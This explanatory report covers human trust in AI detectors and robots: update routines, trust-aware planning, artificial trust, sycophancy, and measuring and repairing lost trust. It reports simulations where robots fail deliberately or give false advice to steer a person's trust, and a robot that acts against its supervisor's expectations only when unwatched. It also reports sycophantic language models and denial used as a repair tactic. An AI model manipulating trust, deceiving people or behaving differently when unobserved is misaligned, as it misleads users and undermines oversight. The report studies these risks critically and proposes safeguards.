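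An explanation can't help much if the errors have no pattern. If the new version's 10 errors were scattered at random, the analyst could never learn which images to check. Her best policy would be to accept everything, which would earn 500 points, so she would be far better off with the old version. The trainer couldn't detect this problem from the new version's accuracy, which would still be 90%, or its compatibility, which could still be 0.90.

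Sometimes the engineers can avoid the choice. If the software can tell day from night, they could run the old version by day and the new one at night. The analyst would then earn 988 points once she had learned to check for fog.

### A routine for each update

The routine below applies these findings to the analyst. The game supports caution about new errors, and Solomon and colleagues' experiment supports side-by-side comparison. The order and timing of the steps are matters of judgement.

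1. Before release, the engineers run both versions on the same archived images with known answers, and sort the changed answers by condition. This takes none of the analyst's time, so they should use thousands of images. With only 80 old successes, a measured score of 0.90 could easily reflect a true score anywhere from 0.82 to 0.95.
2. Before she uses the new version, the trainer tells her that it has changed, where it has got worse and where it has improved, with numbers. The bad news should come first. Each new error she accepts costs her 50 points compared with the right answer she used to get, while each improvement she fails to use costs her only 6.
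3. She then rehearses images on which the versions disagree. In the example there are 26 of these, 18 corrected errors and 8 new ones. She sees both answers and then the truth. As with any hand-picked errors, an ordinary mix of images should follow, since the new version is wrong on 31% of the disagreements but only 10% of images overall.
4. The trainer takes the measurements already planned for each retraining, leaving the second set until after the rehearsal, and asks for the short trust rating and expected accuracy again after about a week of normal work. The trainer should ask separately about the conditions that changed, such as snow. Any mathematical model of her trust needs a forgetting factor or a reset at this point, and alarm rules for lost trust can watch the log in between.
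5. The engineers hold the update back if it adds errors that she can't learn to recognise on images she accepts unchecked, and those errors cost more than the improvements gain. They should also wait if they expect to replace it before it has made up the cost of learning it, or if the trainer can't brief everyone before the next shift. An update that fixes a dangerous fault is an exception and should go out at once with a warning.

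If the accuracy she expects on snow images hasn't fallen after the rehearsal, the trainer should repeat those images before she works with the new version.

### When both partners adapt

This routine leaves most of the adjustment to people. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019) propose that the machine should also act to keep trust accurate. It would compare its estimate of what its partner expects with what it can do. If the partner expects too much, the machine would lower those expectations ("dampening"), for example by warning that it may do badly in the current conditions or by asking for help. If the partner expects too little, it would try to raise expectations, for example by explaining what caused an earlier mistake.

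To keep the analyst's trust accurate as it changes, the machine must predict when it is about to make an error. A warning before an error gives her a chance to catch it, but needless warnings may reduce her trust over time. Since her break-even reliability is 0.88, warnings that make her examine an image are worthwhile in the short run if more than 12% of them precede real errors.

The theory also includes relationship equity, a running balance of good and bad experience between partners. A large positive balance helps a relationship survive a failure. After an update this could be a disadvantage, because an analyst with years of good experience may dismiss the new version's first errors when she should be paying attention to them.

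De Visser, Peeters and colleagues say the model is not ready for computational implementation, and they deliberately leave open how to measure trust. Their list of ways to restore trust includes blaming someone else and stating that no error occurred. Both tactics could raise trust while making it less accurate.

By 2023, de Visser and colleagues were calling the goal "mutually adaptive trust calibration" and had tested parts of it. In their work with four uncrewed aircraft, both telling people how reliable each aircraft was and giving them practice scenarios produced the best checking rates and response times. Only the people adapted, because the aircraft's reliability was fixed. An earlier study they cite found that people's trust in uncrewed vehicles rose with experience even though the vehicles made many mistakes, so time together won't necessarily correct overtrust. Testing the full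 proposal would take a machine that tracks its partner's trust and changes its behaviour in response. The assistant in *Adjust for Trust* does this using a rating from 0 to 10 after every decision.

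## Machines that adjust their behaviour to the person's trust

A machine can use an estimate of the analyst's trust to decide what to do next, such as whether to show her a warning or which task to take on first. Aptima planned TRUST'M to work this way. But a machine that can change a person's trust can do so in the wrong direction or by dishonest means.

### Planning when trust is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The designer lists the possible states, the available actions, the chance that each action turns one state into another, and the reward for each result. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The machine can't observe the whole state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation,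 and picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. These can include actions that bring little immediate reward but reveal more about the hidden state.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) models the person's trust as a variable that the robot cannot observe directly. In the paper's task, a robot arm and a person clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table.

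- **State:** the objects still on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust from 1 to 7, which it can't.
- **Actions:** the robot reaches for an object, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object.
- **Reward:** points that depend on the object and the result.

| Result | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
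| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers estimated the chances from 222 people who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in and rated their trust. In the model, a person who trusts the robot more expects it to succeed with a higher probability, *b*. The chance that the person lets it take the glass is *S*(3*b* − 9(1 − *b*)), where *S* is the logistic function. This chance is 14% when *b* is 0.6 and 86% when *b* is 0.9. Dropping a bottle carries no penalty, so people mostly let the robot try one even if they hardly trust it.

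A robot that never fails should therefore start with the bottles. It earns an average of 0.43 points if it reaches for the glass while *b* is 0.6, but 2.57 if it waits until its successes have raised *b* to 0.9.

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored trust and went for the most valuable object first. They tested the two planners with 201 people using videos and 20 people using a real arm, and the robot always succeeded. With the trust-based planner, people stepped in to save the glass 31% less often in the videos and 71% less often with the real arm, and teams scored significantly more points. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so the gain seems to have come from better timing. The researchers didn't test a fixed rule of moving the safest objects first, which would have produced much the same order without estimating trust.

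They then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try loses 7.8 points on average, so the person ought to step in. The robot could also fail on purpose. The highest-scoring plan began with the can, to test the person's trust. If the person stepped in, the robot went on to the glass. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles, so that the person would trust it less and step in when it reached for the glass.

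For this simulation, the researchers cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points. Dropping three bottles then loses the team 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes a rescue at least 12 percentage points more likely. At the original reward, it would have to make a rescue at least 38 percentage points more likely. The paper's abstract mentions deliberate failure alongside the human experiments, but no participant worked with a robot that failed deliberately.

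### Planning over repeated tasks

A robot that works repeatedly for the same supervisor can build trust early and use it later. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and colleagues have the robot choose between the route its supervisor expects and the most efficient route, which may look wrong to a supervisor with a different map. Trust has four levels, and taking the expected route raises it by one. Taking the most efficient route lowers trust if the supervisor is watching but raises it if not, because the supervisor then learns only that the robot reached its goal. Under the policy they tested, the robot took the expected route at the two lower levels of trust and the most efficient route at the two higher ones.

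The researchers tested this policy with 79 people over ten rounds. After each round, people answered four questions about their trust in the robot, so it didn't have to infer it. Trust in the last round averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that picked routes at random and 0.39 for one that always took the lowest-cost route. A robot that always took the expected route gained trust faster, but its teams had significantly higher costs. The researchers excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, which probably removed some of the most trusting participants.

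Under this policy, the robot does things its supervisor would object to only when the supervisor is unlikely to be watching. That is harmless only if the robot's map is correct, which Zahedi and colleagues assume. For a robot that may be wrong, they suggest a heavy penalty for failing while unwatched, so that it doesn't gain more trust than it deserves.

### The machine's estimate of the person

Two-way trust also requires the machine to judge the person. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, call this judgement artificial trust. It consists of beliefs about the person's competence (whether they can do the task) and willingness (whether they will). The machine has to infer both from behaviour, and the researchers knew of no method at the time that had let a machine do this successfully while working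 with people.

The two beliefs can lead to different decisions about who should do a task. Suppose the analyst is right on 90% of night images when she examines them carefully. Late in a shift she does this only 60% of the time and otherwise guesses with 50% accuracy, so her expected accuracy is 74%. A colleague who is always careful and is right on 80% would be the better choice, but a machine that estimated only competence would choose the analyst. The remedy also differs, because a tired analyst needs a break and an unskilled one needs practice.

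In her Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) found that people often chose tasks by weighing the reward against the effort and time. She argues that the qualities that make a person trustworthy depend on the task. If success only requires being somewhere on time, punctuality may be the only quality that matters. Because a person's willingness is hard to infer, she suggests that machines ask about it directly. In one of her studies, people wanted a robot teammate to consider their preferences when little was at stake, but cared more about efficiency when a task was urgent or a mistake would be serious.

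The dissertation also proposes that the machine's trust in a person affects the person's trust in the machine. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen. The machine divides the work according to its estimate of the person, the person reacts to that division and to how the machine explains it, and the resulting change in the person's behaviour alters the estimate. An analyst who stops receiving night images without explanation may well conclude that the detector is unfair or broken. The loop is plausible, but neither source shows how large the effect is. The 2024 paper only set out a plan for testing part of the loop, and a proposition in a Dutch dissertation is a claim that the candidate is prepared to defend.

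During training, the machine should not give every task to whoever does it best. If it sends all the hard images to an analyst's colleague, the analyst can't practise on them and the machine gets no new evidence about her skill, so its low estimate of her could last indefinitely. The trainer should reserve a random share of every type of image for her, whatever the machine's estimate.

### What happens when trust earns a reward

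If designers reward a machine for being trusted, it can earn the reward without getting any better at its job. The Beta model, with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, predicts that trust in the early 70% detector will settle at 0.48. There are several ways to raise that figure:

- **Picking easy tasks.** If the detector answers only daylight images, trust settles at 0.88. This is sensible if the analyst knows why it skips the night images, but misleading if she assumes it would do as well on them.
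- **Hiding errors.** If she never learns about half of its errors, trust settles at 0.65.
- **Agreeing with her.** If the detector adopts her answer whenever they disagree, she sees no disagreements at all. A beginner who is right on 60% of images would then stay at 60%, though she could reach 70% by accepting the detector's original answers.

In Chen and colleagues' simulation, a planner rewarded only for trust found a plan that made the person less likely to see the robot fail. It had a robot that usually dropped the glass reach for it first, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to step in. This plan averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the plan that maximised the team's score.

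Rewarding a robot only for the team's results can lead it to manipulate the person. That reward led to the deliberate failures with the bottles, and Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found that it led to another form of manipulation. In their simulation, a robot scouts 15 sites and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. The team loses points for injuries and for wasted time.

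The robot's behaviour depended on what it assumed about people with low trust. If it assumed that they ignore its advice and decide for themselves, it advised them honestly. If it assumed that they do the opposite of what it recommends, it gave them false advice so that they would do the right thing. It also lowered their trust when trust was near the middle of the scale, because failures change trust faster than successes and very low trust was as useful as very high trust.

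Guo and colleagues corrected most of this with what they call a trust-seeking reward. Despite its name, the reward is a bonus for recommendations that turn out to be right, not for a high trust rating. It shrinks from about 30 points at the first site to almost nothing at the last, so at the last site the robot would still mislead a person with low trust.

The bonus lowered the average score when the robot's assumption was correct, from −768 to −833 with an accurate robot and low initial trust. If people instead ignored the advice, the bonus improved the score from −809 to −763. Manipulation therefore helped only when the robot had guessed correctly how people would react. No people took part, so the study can't show how often anyone would do the opposite of what a robot advised. *ToP-ToM* (2023) reports the same kind of reverse psychology from a robot trained without regard to trust in a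 simulated cheating game.

### Flattery by language models

Developers of language models often train them on users' approval, which is close to rewarding trust. The result can be sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) report in *Invisible Saboteurs* that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training a model for warmth can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief.

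The evidence that people trust flattering models more is mixed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated it about 8% higher on competence and about 9% higher on morality than the comparison group rated theirs. But the researchers had told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people may have rated it lower because it was hostile.

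Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and tested how often its answers were still right after repeated pushback. It was right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% as an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree strongly. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions or a mildly flattering one. They gave the accuracy-first version 3.73 out of 5 for trust and the ordinary one 4.26. The flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one.

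Extra flattery may add no trust because ordinary models already flatter, or because people notice excessive flattery. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, the model's agreement with users raised trust when its tone was neutral but lowered trust when it also complimented them.

Bo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that sycophancy harms people's work. They had 24 novices try to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. People achieved about 5% of the possible improvement with the sycophantic chatbot and 49% with the corrective one. Participants rated both equally reliable, and 71% didn't notice the sycophancy. The study was small, and the corrective chatbot had an unusual advantage, because a second model with access to the solutions had supplied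 it with a description of what each person misunderstood.

Flattery also seems to affect how people judge themselves. In Cheng and colleagues' live study, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Naveed and Fain, however, found no detectable difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of emails they wrote with the model's feedback.

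*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. In the study, 1,500 people made economic and other decisions across 30 tasks. The ordinary chatbot made 63% more arguments for the option a person already favoured than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people without AI advice, and accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. A more sycophantic version brought people together less, and users found it less useful.

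The studies' different comparisons help reconcile these results. Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattering advice with no advice, while Bo and colleagues compared it with advice that corrected mistakes. Flattering advice can be better than none and still much worse than honest advice. A trainer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs the comparison with honest advice, and shouldn't rely on users' trust ratings to identify the better version.

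### Whether machines should adjust trust at all

The best argument for letting machines adjust trust is that people often can't correct overtrust themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic questions with AI assistants. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they trusted the always-correct assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-correct one. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. An analyst who waits weeks to learn whether her detector was right is in much the same position as the people without feedback, and a warning based on its test record could reach her long before she learned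 from experience that she trusted it too much.

The main objection to this adjustment is that it can manage the person instead of informing her. A robot that drops bottles on purpose gets its partner to rescue the glass, but it also falsely teaches her that it can't handle bottles. Her overall trust may then be closer to the right level while her beliefs about particular tasks are less accurate. If she finds out that the drops were deliberate, the robot's real failures will also become hard to interpret. The estimate of trust may also be wrong, for example if the detector classifies an analyst's growing skill as distrust.

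Neither argument rules out adjusting behaviour honestly. If the detector is unreliable in fog and the analyst seems not to know this, the detector should tell her. It doesn't need to make mistakes on purpose to warn her. Chen and colleagues considered deliberate failure partly because their robot arm couldn't speak. If a warning light had prompted people to rescue the glass just as often, the robot would not have lost 0.9 points on the bottles.

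### Safeguards

Designers should reward the team's results instead of trust, but both robot simulations show that this isn't enough. The reward should also account for the lasting harm of false beliefs, or the machine will be able to mislead someone without penalty. A bonus for correct advice, like the one Guo and colleagues used, is a reasonable start as long as it lasts until the work ends.

It is safer still to leave dishonest actions out of the plan. The machine could choose when to show its confidence, its past accuracy or a warning, but it could not fail on purpose, give advice it rates as probably wrong or deny a failure. This rule is a judgement based on the simulations, and none of these studies tested it on people. One check is whether a signal would still work if the person knew why the machine had sent it. A warning about fog would still work, unlike a bottle dropped on purpose.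 Starting with easy tasks passes this check only if the machine says they are easy, because otherwise a run of successes makes it seem more capable than it is.

Someone should also audit trust calibration separately from approval and team scores. Naveed and Fain recommend evaluating a model's reliability, users' opinions of it and the results of their work together. The trainer could switch the adjustments on and off in randomly chosen weeks and ask the analyst at the end of each week how many of 100 night images the detector will get right. If the true figure is 45 and she says 50 in weeks without the adjustments but 60 in weeks with them, the adjustments are increasing her overtrust of the detector, even if she likes it more. The engineers should keep her answers out of the data the machine learns from, because the machine could otherwise learn to influence them.

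## Detecting a loss of trust and measuring its size

The analyst's trust will probably fall after the detector makes a bad mistake, and she may be right to trust it less. To judge whether she is right, the trainer needs measurements of her trust from before and after the mistake, and of the detector's reliability over the same period.

### Five measures of a loss

In this hypothetical example, trust is the share of the detector's answers that the analyst expects to be right. She estimates it at the end of every session. Her estimate is 0.80 until a session full of errors, when it falls to 0.50. Over the next five sessions it rises to 0.56, 0.60, 0.63, 0.65 and 0.65.

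| Measure | How to calculate it | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the drop | Trust before the failure minus the lowest trust after it | 0.30 |
| Share recovered | The rise since the lowest point, divided by the size of the drop | 0.15 / 0.30, or 50% |
| Time to recover | Sessions from the lowest point until trust reaches a target level | Four sessions to reach 0.65, and not yet back to 0.80 |
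| Area under the trust curve | The sum of all estimates from the failure onwards | 3.59, against 4.80 if she had stayed at 0.80 |
| Ratio of loss to gain | The average fall after one failure, divided by the average rise after one success | Needs an estimate after every image |

The area combines the depth of a loss with its length. If she had gone straight from 0.50 to 0.65 and stayed there, the drop and the share recovered would be the same, but the area would be 3.75.

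### When the drop is a correction

The analyst's estimated trust fell from 0.80 to 0.50 after the bad session and has since recovered halfway, to 0.65. If the detector is right on 65% of images, her trust now matches its accuracy. It was 15 points too high before the session and 15 points too low straight afterwards, and a full recovery to 0.80 would make it too high again. If the detector is right on 95% of images, her trust was already 15 points too low before the session and is now 30 points too low.

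The trainer can correct the area in the same way, by adding up the gaps between her estimates and the detector's reliability. Her total shortfall is 1.21 when measured from 0.80 but only 0.31 when measured from 0.65, so about three-quarters of the apparent loss was overtrust disappearing.

Every measure of lost or recovered trust therefore needs to be compared with the machine's reliability. In Kalluri's simulation, trust in the most reliable robots rose 18 points but still ended 52 points below what their performance warranted.

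The size of a drop in trust doesn't show how much harm it does. A drop from 0.80 to 0.50 doesn't change what the analyst should do, because both figures are below her break-even reliability of 0.88. A drop from 0.95 to 0.80 is half as large, but it crosses the break-even point and can stop her using a detector that she should rely on.

### Choosing the starting point

The share of lost trust recovered depends heavily on which earlier rating is used as the baseline. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks and counted stock. In the delivery task, trust averaged 76.5 out of 100 after a success, 57.0 after a failure and 65.6 after the robot showed a sad face and apologised. Measured against the 76.5, 44% of the lost trust was recovered. Measured against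 the average of 65.3 from before anyone worked with the robot, the recovery was complete. The 76.5 may have been a brief high after a success, so an average of several earlier ratings is a safer baseline.

When trust drops only slightly, the share of the loss that is recovered can be absurd. In the master's thesis *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) had 40 people build figures from blocks by following a teammate's spoken instructions. The teammate was a human for half of them and a robot for the other half. In the second of three rounds, the teammate left out a block. Before the third, it apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better.

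| Teammate | Trust after round 1 | After the mistake | After round 3 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 | 85% |
| Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 | 248% |

The robot's 248% is high because trust in it had dropped by only 0.33, and people still trusted it less than the human at the end. That small drop is misleading. Competence ratings fell about equally, by 2.0 points for the human and 1.8 for the robot, but the robot's benevolence ratings rose from 3.36 to 4.54 over the same round, which hid most of the loss in its overall score. People may have warmed to the robot as they got used to it, or liked it for taking the blame. Guo had no group with an error-free teammate, so the study can't separate these explanations. A trainer looking for damage from an error should track competence ratings separately.

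Trust can also end above its starting level and still be lower than it would have been without a failure. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, people bet $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The score was the confidence rating, made negative for a bet on the coin, so it ranged from −5 to 5.

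After one failure and two successes, people's trust scores were higher than before they had seen the robot. But the scores averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for people whose first video had ended in success. The second group had also seen one more success, which may explain part of the gap. A trainer with only one analyst has no comparison group, but could compare the analyst's trust with a model's forecast of what it would have been without the failure.

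### How fast trust falls and rises

In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017) used a simulated glass factory to measure how quickly people lost and gained trust. The 21 participants decided whether to pass or examine each drinking glass, with advice from four automatic monitors that were right 100%, 90%, 80% or 70% of the time. They used each monitor for 30 trials. After every trial, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the monitor.

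One failure lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by 0.203, and five raised it by hardly more (0.205). Yu and colleagues conclude that each further failure lowers trust by more than the one before. Their figures support this only for the third failure, because the second lowered trust by a further 0.15, less than the first. Runs of three failures were also rare, and each person probably experienced about one.

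Four successes raised trust by about 0.05 each, so a failure lowered trust about 3.3 times as much as a success raised it. At that ratio, trust should hold steady when a machine is right about 77% of the time, since 77 gains of 0.05 roughly cancel 23 losses of 0.17. Consistent with this, trust declined in the 70% monitor but not in the 80% monitor.

The ratio is more useful than the sizes because Yu and colleagues rescaled each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. Someone whose ratings ranged only from 4 to 6 therefore looks as volatile as someone who used the whole scale.

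Ratios from other work are lower. The weights that Guo and Yang used to illustrate the Beta model give 2.5, and Naderi and colleagues' delivery task gives about 1.7. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people who adjusted a trust slider moved it down by an average of 14.7 points with a robot that misplaced half its items, and up by an average of 16.3 with one that was always right. These averages suggest a ratio below 1, but people mostly moved the slider near the end of a set of four grasps, so a single change could cover both successes and failures. The ratio is reliable only if people rate their trust after every result.

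Experience also changes how quickly trust falls and rises. In the glass factory, the loss of trust after a failure shrank steadily over the 30 trials. The gain after a success was largest between about trials 10 and 18, then shrank as well. The same drop in trust is therefore more surprising in an analyst who has used one version of a detector for months than in a newcomer.

### An alarm for overrides

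The log can show when it is worth asking the analyst for an extra estimate. If she normally overrides 10% of the detector's answers, the chance of four or more overrides in ten images is

1 − Σ<sub>k=0…3</sub> C(10, *k*) × 0.1<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.9<sup>10−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3%. A simple rule is to look into any batch of ten with at least four overrides.

An analyst who handles 100 images a day completes ten batches, so the rule will give a false alarm on about 12% of days, and more often if hard images tend to arrive together. It also reacts slowly to moderate changes. If her override rate triples to 30%, each batch has a 35% chance of setting off the alarm, so detecting the change takes about 30 images on average. Both faults are tolerable if an alarm leads only to a few questions.

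The normal override rate has to come from the same type of image and the same version of the detector. If she usually overrides half of its answers on night images, a batch of ten will set off the alarm 83% of the time even when nothing has changed.

The glass factory results give some support for watching behaviour. From about trial 19, average trust and average reliance were correlated at 0.92, 0.86 and 0.76 for the 90%, 80% and 70% monitors. But these figures use averages over 21 people and ten trials at a time, which removes most of the noise a trainer would see in one person's log. The correlation over the whole block with the 90% monitor was only 0.06.

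Before trying to restore trust, the trainer should rule out the other causes of a rise in overrides.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| A run of hard images | Compare her overrides on familiar, easy types from the same day |
| A worse detector | Score recent answers against known labels, and look for an update or a change in the image source |
| Her growing skill | Look at her accuracy on images where the software withholds the detector's answer |
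| Higher stakes or a lighter workload | Check the task log and the number of images per hour |
| New instructions | Ask her supervisor |
| A change in her self-confidence | Ask how many of 100 images she expects to get right herself |
| Lower trust in the detector | Ask how many of 100 images of that type she expects it to get right |

A person's own performance deserves attention even when their trust in the machine really has fallen. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* that drops in a robot's reliability changed people's trust and how often they switched its level of autonomy. But people's trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

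### What makes the loss larger

**Type of error.** In Violette and colleagues' experiment, scores fell by 3.40 when the robot failed to grip the bottle, 2.46 when it froze, 1.68 when it put a marker in a mug, and 0.67 when it threw away a stapler. When it threw away a reusable thermos, scores rose slightly, and 42% of viewers thought it had succeeded. The differences between the five failures narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for strong evidence, but they suggest that people lose less trust in a machine that smoothly does the wrong thing than in one that fumbles or freezes. This is worrying if the wrong action is more harmful than doing nothing.

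**Competence or integrity.** In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), people followed a partner through a simulated military mission until they ran into a hazard. The partner then explained that it had either failed to detect the threat or knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. The explanation restored ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity after the error, but only ability after the deliberate choice. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot. The study shows that trust was harder to repair after a deliberate choice, but because people learned the cause from the explanation, it doesn't show which loss was larger at first. An analyst who learns that engineers deliberately set her detector to miss more vehicles in exchange for fewer false alarms may react as people did to the deliberate choice.

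**Error severity and timing.** Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had labelled for military security or social media moderation. The AI made at most one error, always a false alarm. Trust averaged 2.72 out of 5 when a severe error came last and 3.35 when a mild error came last. However, among people who saw an error, the combined effect of severity and timing was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Freel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rossi and others in which severe errors reduced trust more when they came at the start.

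The evidence conflicts partly because a final rating mixes the size of a loss with the time available to recover from it. If an early failure lowers trust by 20 points and half the remaining loss comes back every five images, only 5 points are still missing after ten images. A late failure that lowers trust by 10 points will then look twice as bad if the trainer asks for a rating immediately afterwards. Freel and colleagues asked only once, at the end, so they couldn't separate the size of the loss from the recovery. In the glass factory study, participants rated their trust after every trial, and early failures caused larger immediate drops than late ones.

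**Repeated and inconsistent failures.** In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people each solved six puzzles with a robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. Each time, it either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grasp one. For 18 people it failed in the same way every time, and for the other 36 it failed in a different way each time.

Trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure and did not change significantly between the second and the third. The glass factory failures that reduced trust so much came one after another, whereas these had a successful puzzle between them. The abstract reports that identical failures damaged trust less than varied ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.36). Varied failures significantly lowered only ratings of the robot's intelligence, and only after the second failure. With 18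 people in one group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust.

Freezing reduced trust less than the other two failures here, although it was one of the most damaging failures in Violette and colleagues' videos. This is most likely because this robot went on to place its piece, while the one in the videos did not finish its task.

Trust depended more on whether the robot acknowledged its failure than on whether the failures matched. The robot continued without comment, said that something might be wrong, or named the fault. After a misplaced piece or a failed grasp, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged a problem, and a vague acknowledgement helped about as much as an exact one. After a freeze, acknowledgement made no significant difference. A trainer comparing two losses of trust should therefore record whether the machine flagged each failure.

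## Repairing trust after a failure

If the analyst's trust in the detector really has fallen, the trainer has to decide whether to try to restore it, and how. Most research on trust repair tests what a machine should say after it fails. These messages seem to help a little, but they can also raise trust in a machine that has not improved.

### Six ways to respond

*Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) defines the first four responses below, which are all verbal. Researchers also study compensation and correction.

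- An apology expresses remorse or regret. It should work by showing that the machine, or whoever runs it, takes the harm seriously, so it bears on benevolence and integrity more than on ability.
- An explanation gives the reason for the failure. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), it should work by informing the person, who can then judge whether the failure is likely to happen again.
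- A promise states an intention to do better. It invites the person to judge the machine by its next performance instead of its last one.
- A denial rejects the blame and often places it elsewhere. If the person believes it, the failure stops counting as evidence against the machine.
- Compensation gives the person something in return for the loss, such as money or help with other work. It reduces the harm, and it is harder to fake than an apology because it costs something.
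- A correction repairs the bad output or, better, removes the fault that caused it.

Removing the fault is the only response to a failure that makes the machine more trustworthy. The other responses make up for damage or change what the person believes about the machine. An explanation can make those beliefs more accurate. If engineers tell an analyst that her detector missed a convoy because it does badly in fog, she should trust it less on foggy images but has no reason to doubt it on clear ones.

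### How much words help

The best evidence is a 2025 meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, which combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants. It compared each repair strategy with no repair, which is essential because trust often recovers by itself as work goes on. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that repair had a statistically significant but small effect, and that apologies and explanations did best. Esterwood described the effect as "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

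By convention, a small effect is around 0.2 standard deviations. In Kox and colleagues' military simulation, trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so an effect of that size would be less than 0.2 points. The failure had lowered ratings by 1.1 points. But a small average effect can include repairs that work well in some cases and backfire in others, so it doesn't show how to respond to a particular failure.

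Repeated failures make repair harder. In an earlier experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and tried to repair trust with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully restored its perceived trustworthiness, which Robert compared to "three strikes and you're out" (World Economic Forum, 2023). *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the robot kept failing, so trust may not have had time to recover between mistakes. People may also have been right, since a robot that has failed three times probably deserves less trust. Esterwood advises making sure a robot has mastered its task before trying to repair trust in it.

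Promises are the riskiest of the honest responses. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites one experiment in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. Even a 95% reliable detector will probably make an error within 20 images, so an analyst who is told "It won't happen again" will probably see that promise broken soon. The engineers can still promise something they control, such as test results by Friday.

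Findings conflict on whether denying a mistake helps repair trust. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), denial worked, as did justifying the mistake and promising to do better. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites work in which denial sometimes did worse than no repair attempt. One likely reason is that studies differ in how easily people can tell that the denial is false.

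*Would You Trust Me Now?* also found that people who were already inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies, so an apology may be least effective for the people whose trust most needs repair.

Actions look more promising, although there is less evidence on them. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective repair in an online experiment where a robot repeatedly broke people's trust. Compensation raised trust and willingness to work with the robot again, and reduced discomfort. In the analyst's case, the engineers could recheck the images she accepted before anyone noticed the fault. This would save her the work and find errors she had passed on.

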